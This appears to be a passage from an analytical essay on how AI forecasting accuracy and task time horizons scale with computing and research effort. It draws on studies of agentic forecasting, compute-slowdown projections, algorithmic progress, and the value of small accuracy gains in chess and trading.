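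Searching for evidence helped more. When GPT-5.5 forecast each event the day before its answer came out, with no limit on searches, it was right 31% of the time, twice as often as when it was given the results of a single search. But longer effort didn't always improve accuracy. In the full simulation, where the same model kept revising its earlier forecasts as news arrived, it was right only 25% of the time. Goel and colleagues think this is partly because agents stay too close to their first answers.

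Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage for systems that read widely. Across eight models, the gain from research correlated strongly with the number of pages a model read (0.83) and only weakly with its accuracy without research (0.24). Kimi K3, one of the heaviest readers, improved its Brier score from 0.236 to 0.183. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and improved from 0.202 to 0.181. Eight models are too few to establish that reading caused the difference, but it is the most likely explanation. The dog argument therefore holds up fairly well for time spent thinking but badly for time spent reading. Even reading stops helping once a system has found whatever evidence is public.

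### Time horizons if computing slows

Time horizons fit the transfer claim best, because they have grown exponentially alongside training compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this relationship using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of methods. They estimate that a time horizon grows as effective compute raised to the power 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and a 4.6-fold increase doubles it.

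The exponent comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their methods. A graph of horizon against computing on logarithmic scales is close to a straight line, though it flattens a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that it flattens, as expected from the argument about data, partly because the largest Llama model was trained on the same text as the smaller ones. When they adjusted for this, a straight line fitted better, but some flattening remained.

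Their other main assumption is that better methods come from experiments, and that computing limits how many experiments researchers can run. If total computing for research grows half as fast, both training and methods slow down, and time horizons also grow half as fast. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. If the flattening is real, the delays are even longer.

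Horizons have since grown faster than either forecast allows. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, but the recent figure is about four. At that pace, the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026 would reach 167 hours, or one working month, by mid-2027. Growth in computing hasn't slowed yet, so this doesn't refute the idea that a slowdown would also slow progress. But a model in which progress is strictly proportional to computing can't explain the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

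Even if time horizons tracked computing growth perfectly, that would support only part of the claim that hardware growth carries over to foresight and planning. Time horizons mainly measure execution, and when computing grows by a factor that multiplies them, weather forecasts and chess ratings have improved only by a fixed amount.

### How much comes from better methods

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that achieve the same performance with less computation. They calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then divide out the growth in training compute. For time horizons to double every seven months, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.5.

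Their estimate is that better methods increase effective compute 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute since 2018 at 4.17-fold a year. Together, these figures imply that methods supplied about 47% of the growth in effective compute, with a range from a third to nearly three-quarters. Faster chips, at 1.41-fold a year, supplied about an eighth, so Moore's law accounts for only a small part of AI's recent progress.

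This division is too simple if finding better methods also takes computing. Researchers find many of them by trying ideas on real models, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and colleagues' main model makes the extreme assumption that only computing limits the discovery of methods. In an appendix they add researchers' labour, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight and computing one-third. Halving the growth of computing then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because training compute still matters directly, and partly because they assume that OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

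That assumption matters more as AI takes over research work. If labour has an exponent of two-thirds, doubling the research work done with the same computers raises the combined input by about 59%. With the exponent of 0.55 that Kwa used in his estimate for Anthropic, it rises by 46%. Either way, AI systems doing research could improve methods faster than computing grows, although they need computing to run. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasts that this will not happen.

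### When a small gain is worth a lot

Even if more computing brings only small gains in accuracy, those gains may be valuable. Branwen's strongest examples are contests, in which being slightly better can win the whole prize. In 2016, the best chess program, Komodo, was rated 476 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. It should score about 94% against him in single games and win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. On the trend Thompson and colleagues found, a 476-point lead takes about 90 times as much computing.

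Small advantages can also be profitable in markets if a trader can use them often enough. Suppose two firms estimate the chances of the same events, and one is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the other by 11. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.002. Whenever they disagree, they trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price halfway between their estimates. If their errors are independent, the better firm gains on average a little over half a cent per contract. It has about a 65% chance of being ahead after 1,000 contracts and is almost certain to be ahead after 100,000. A fee of one cent per contract would turn its average profit into a loss. Wang and colleagues note that trading profitably on good forecasts is harder than making the forecasts, and cite a study in which about 69% of users of the prediction market Polymarket lost money.

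Outside contests, a small gain in accuracy often doesn't change the decision, as with the battery company's choice to reserve a second site. A city deciding how high to build a flood wall may only need to know the risk to within a factor of two. Further accuracy also quickly becomes more expensive if each equal gain takes ten times the computing. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, as it has recently, a developer who didn't want to spend more would wait almost six years for each tenfold increase in computing.

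When machines compete with each other, one machine's lead depends on the ratio of their computing power. If each tenfold increase adds 242 rating points, giving two chess programs ten times the computing power leaves their odds against each other unchanged and puts both 242 points further ahead of people.
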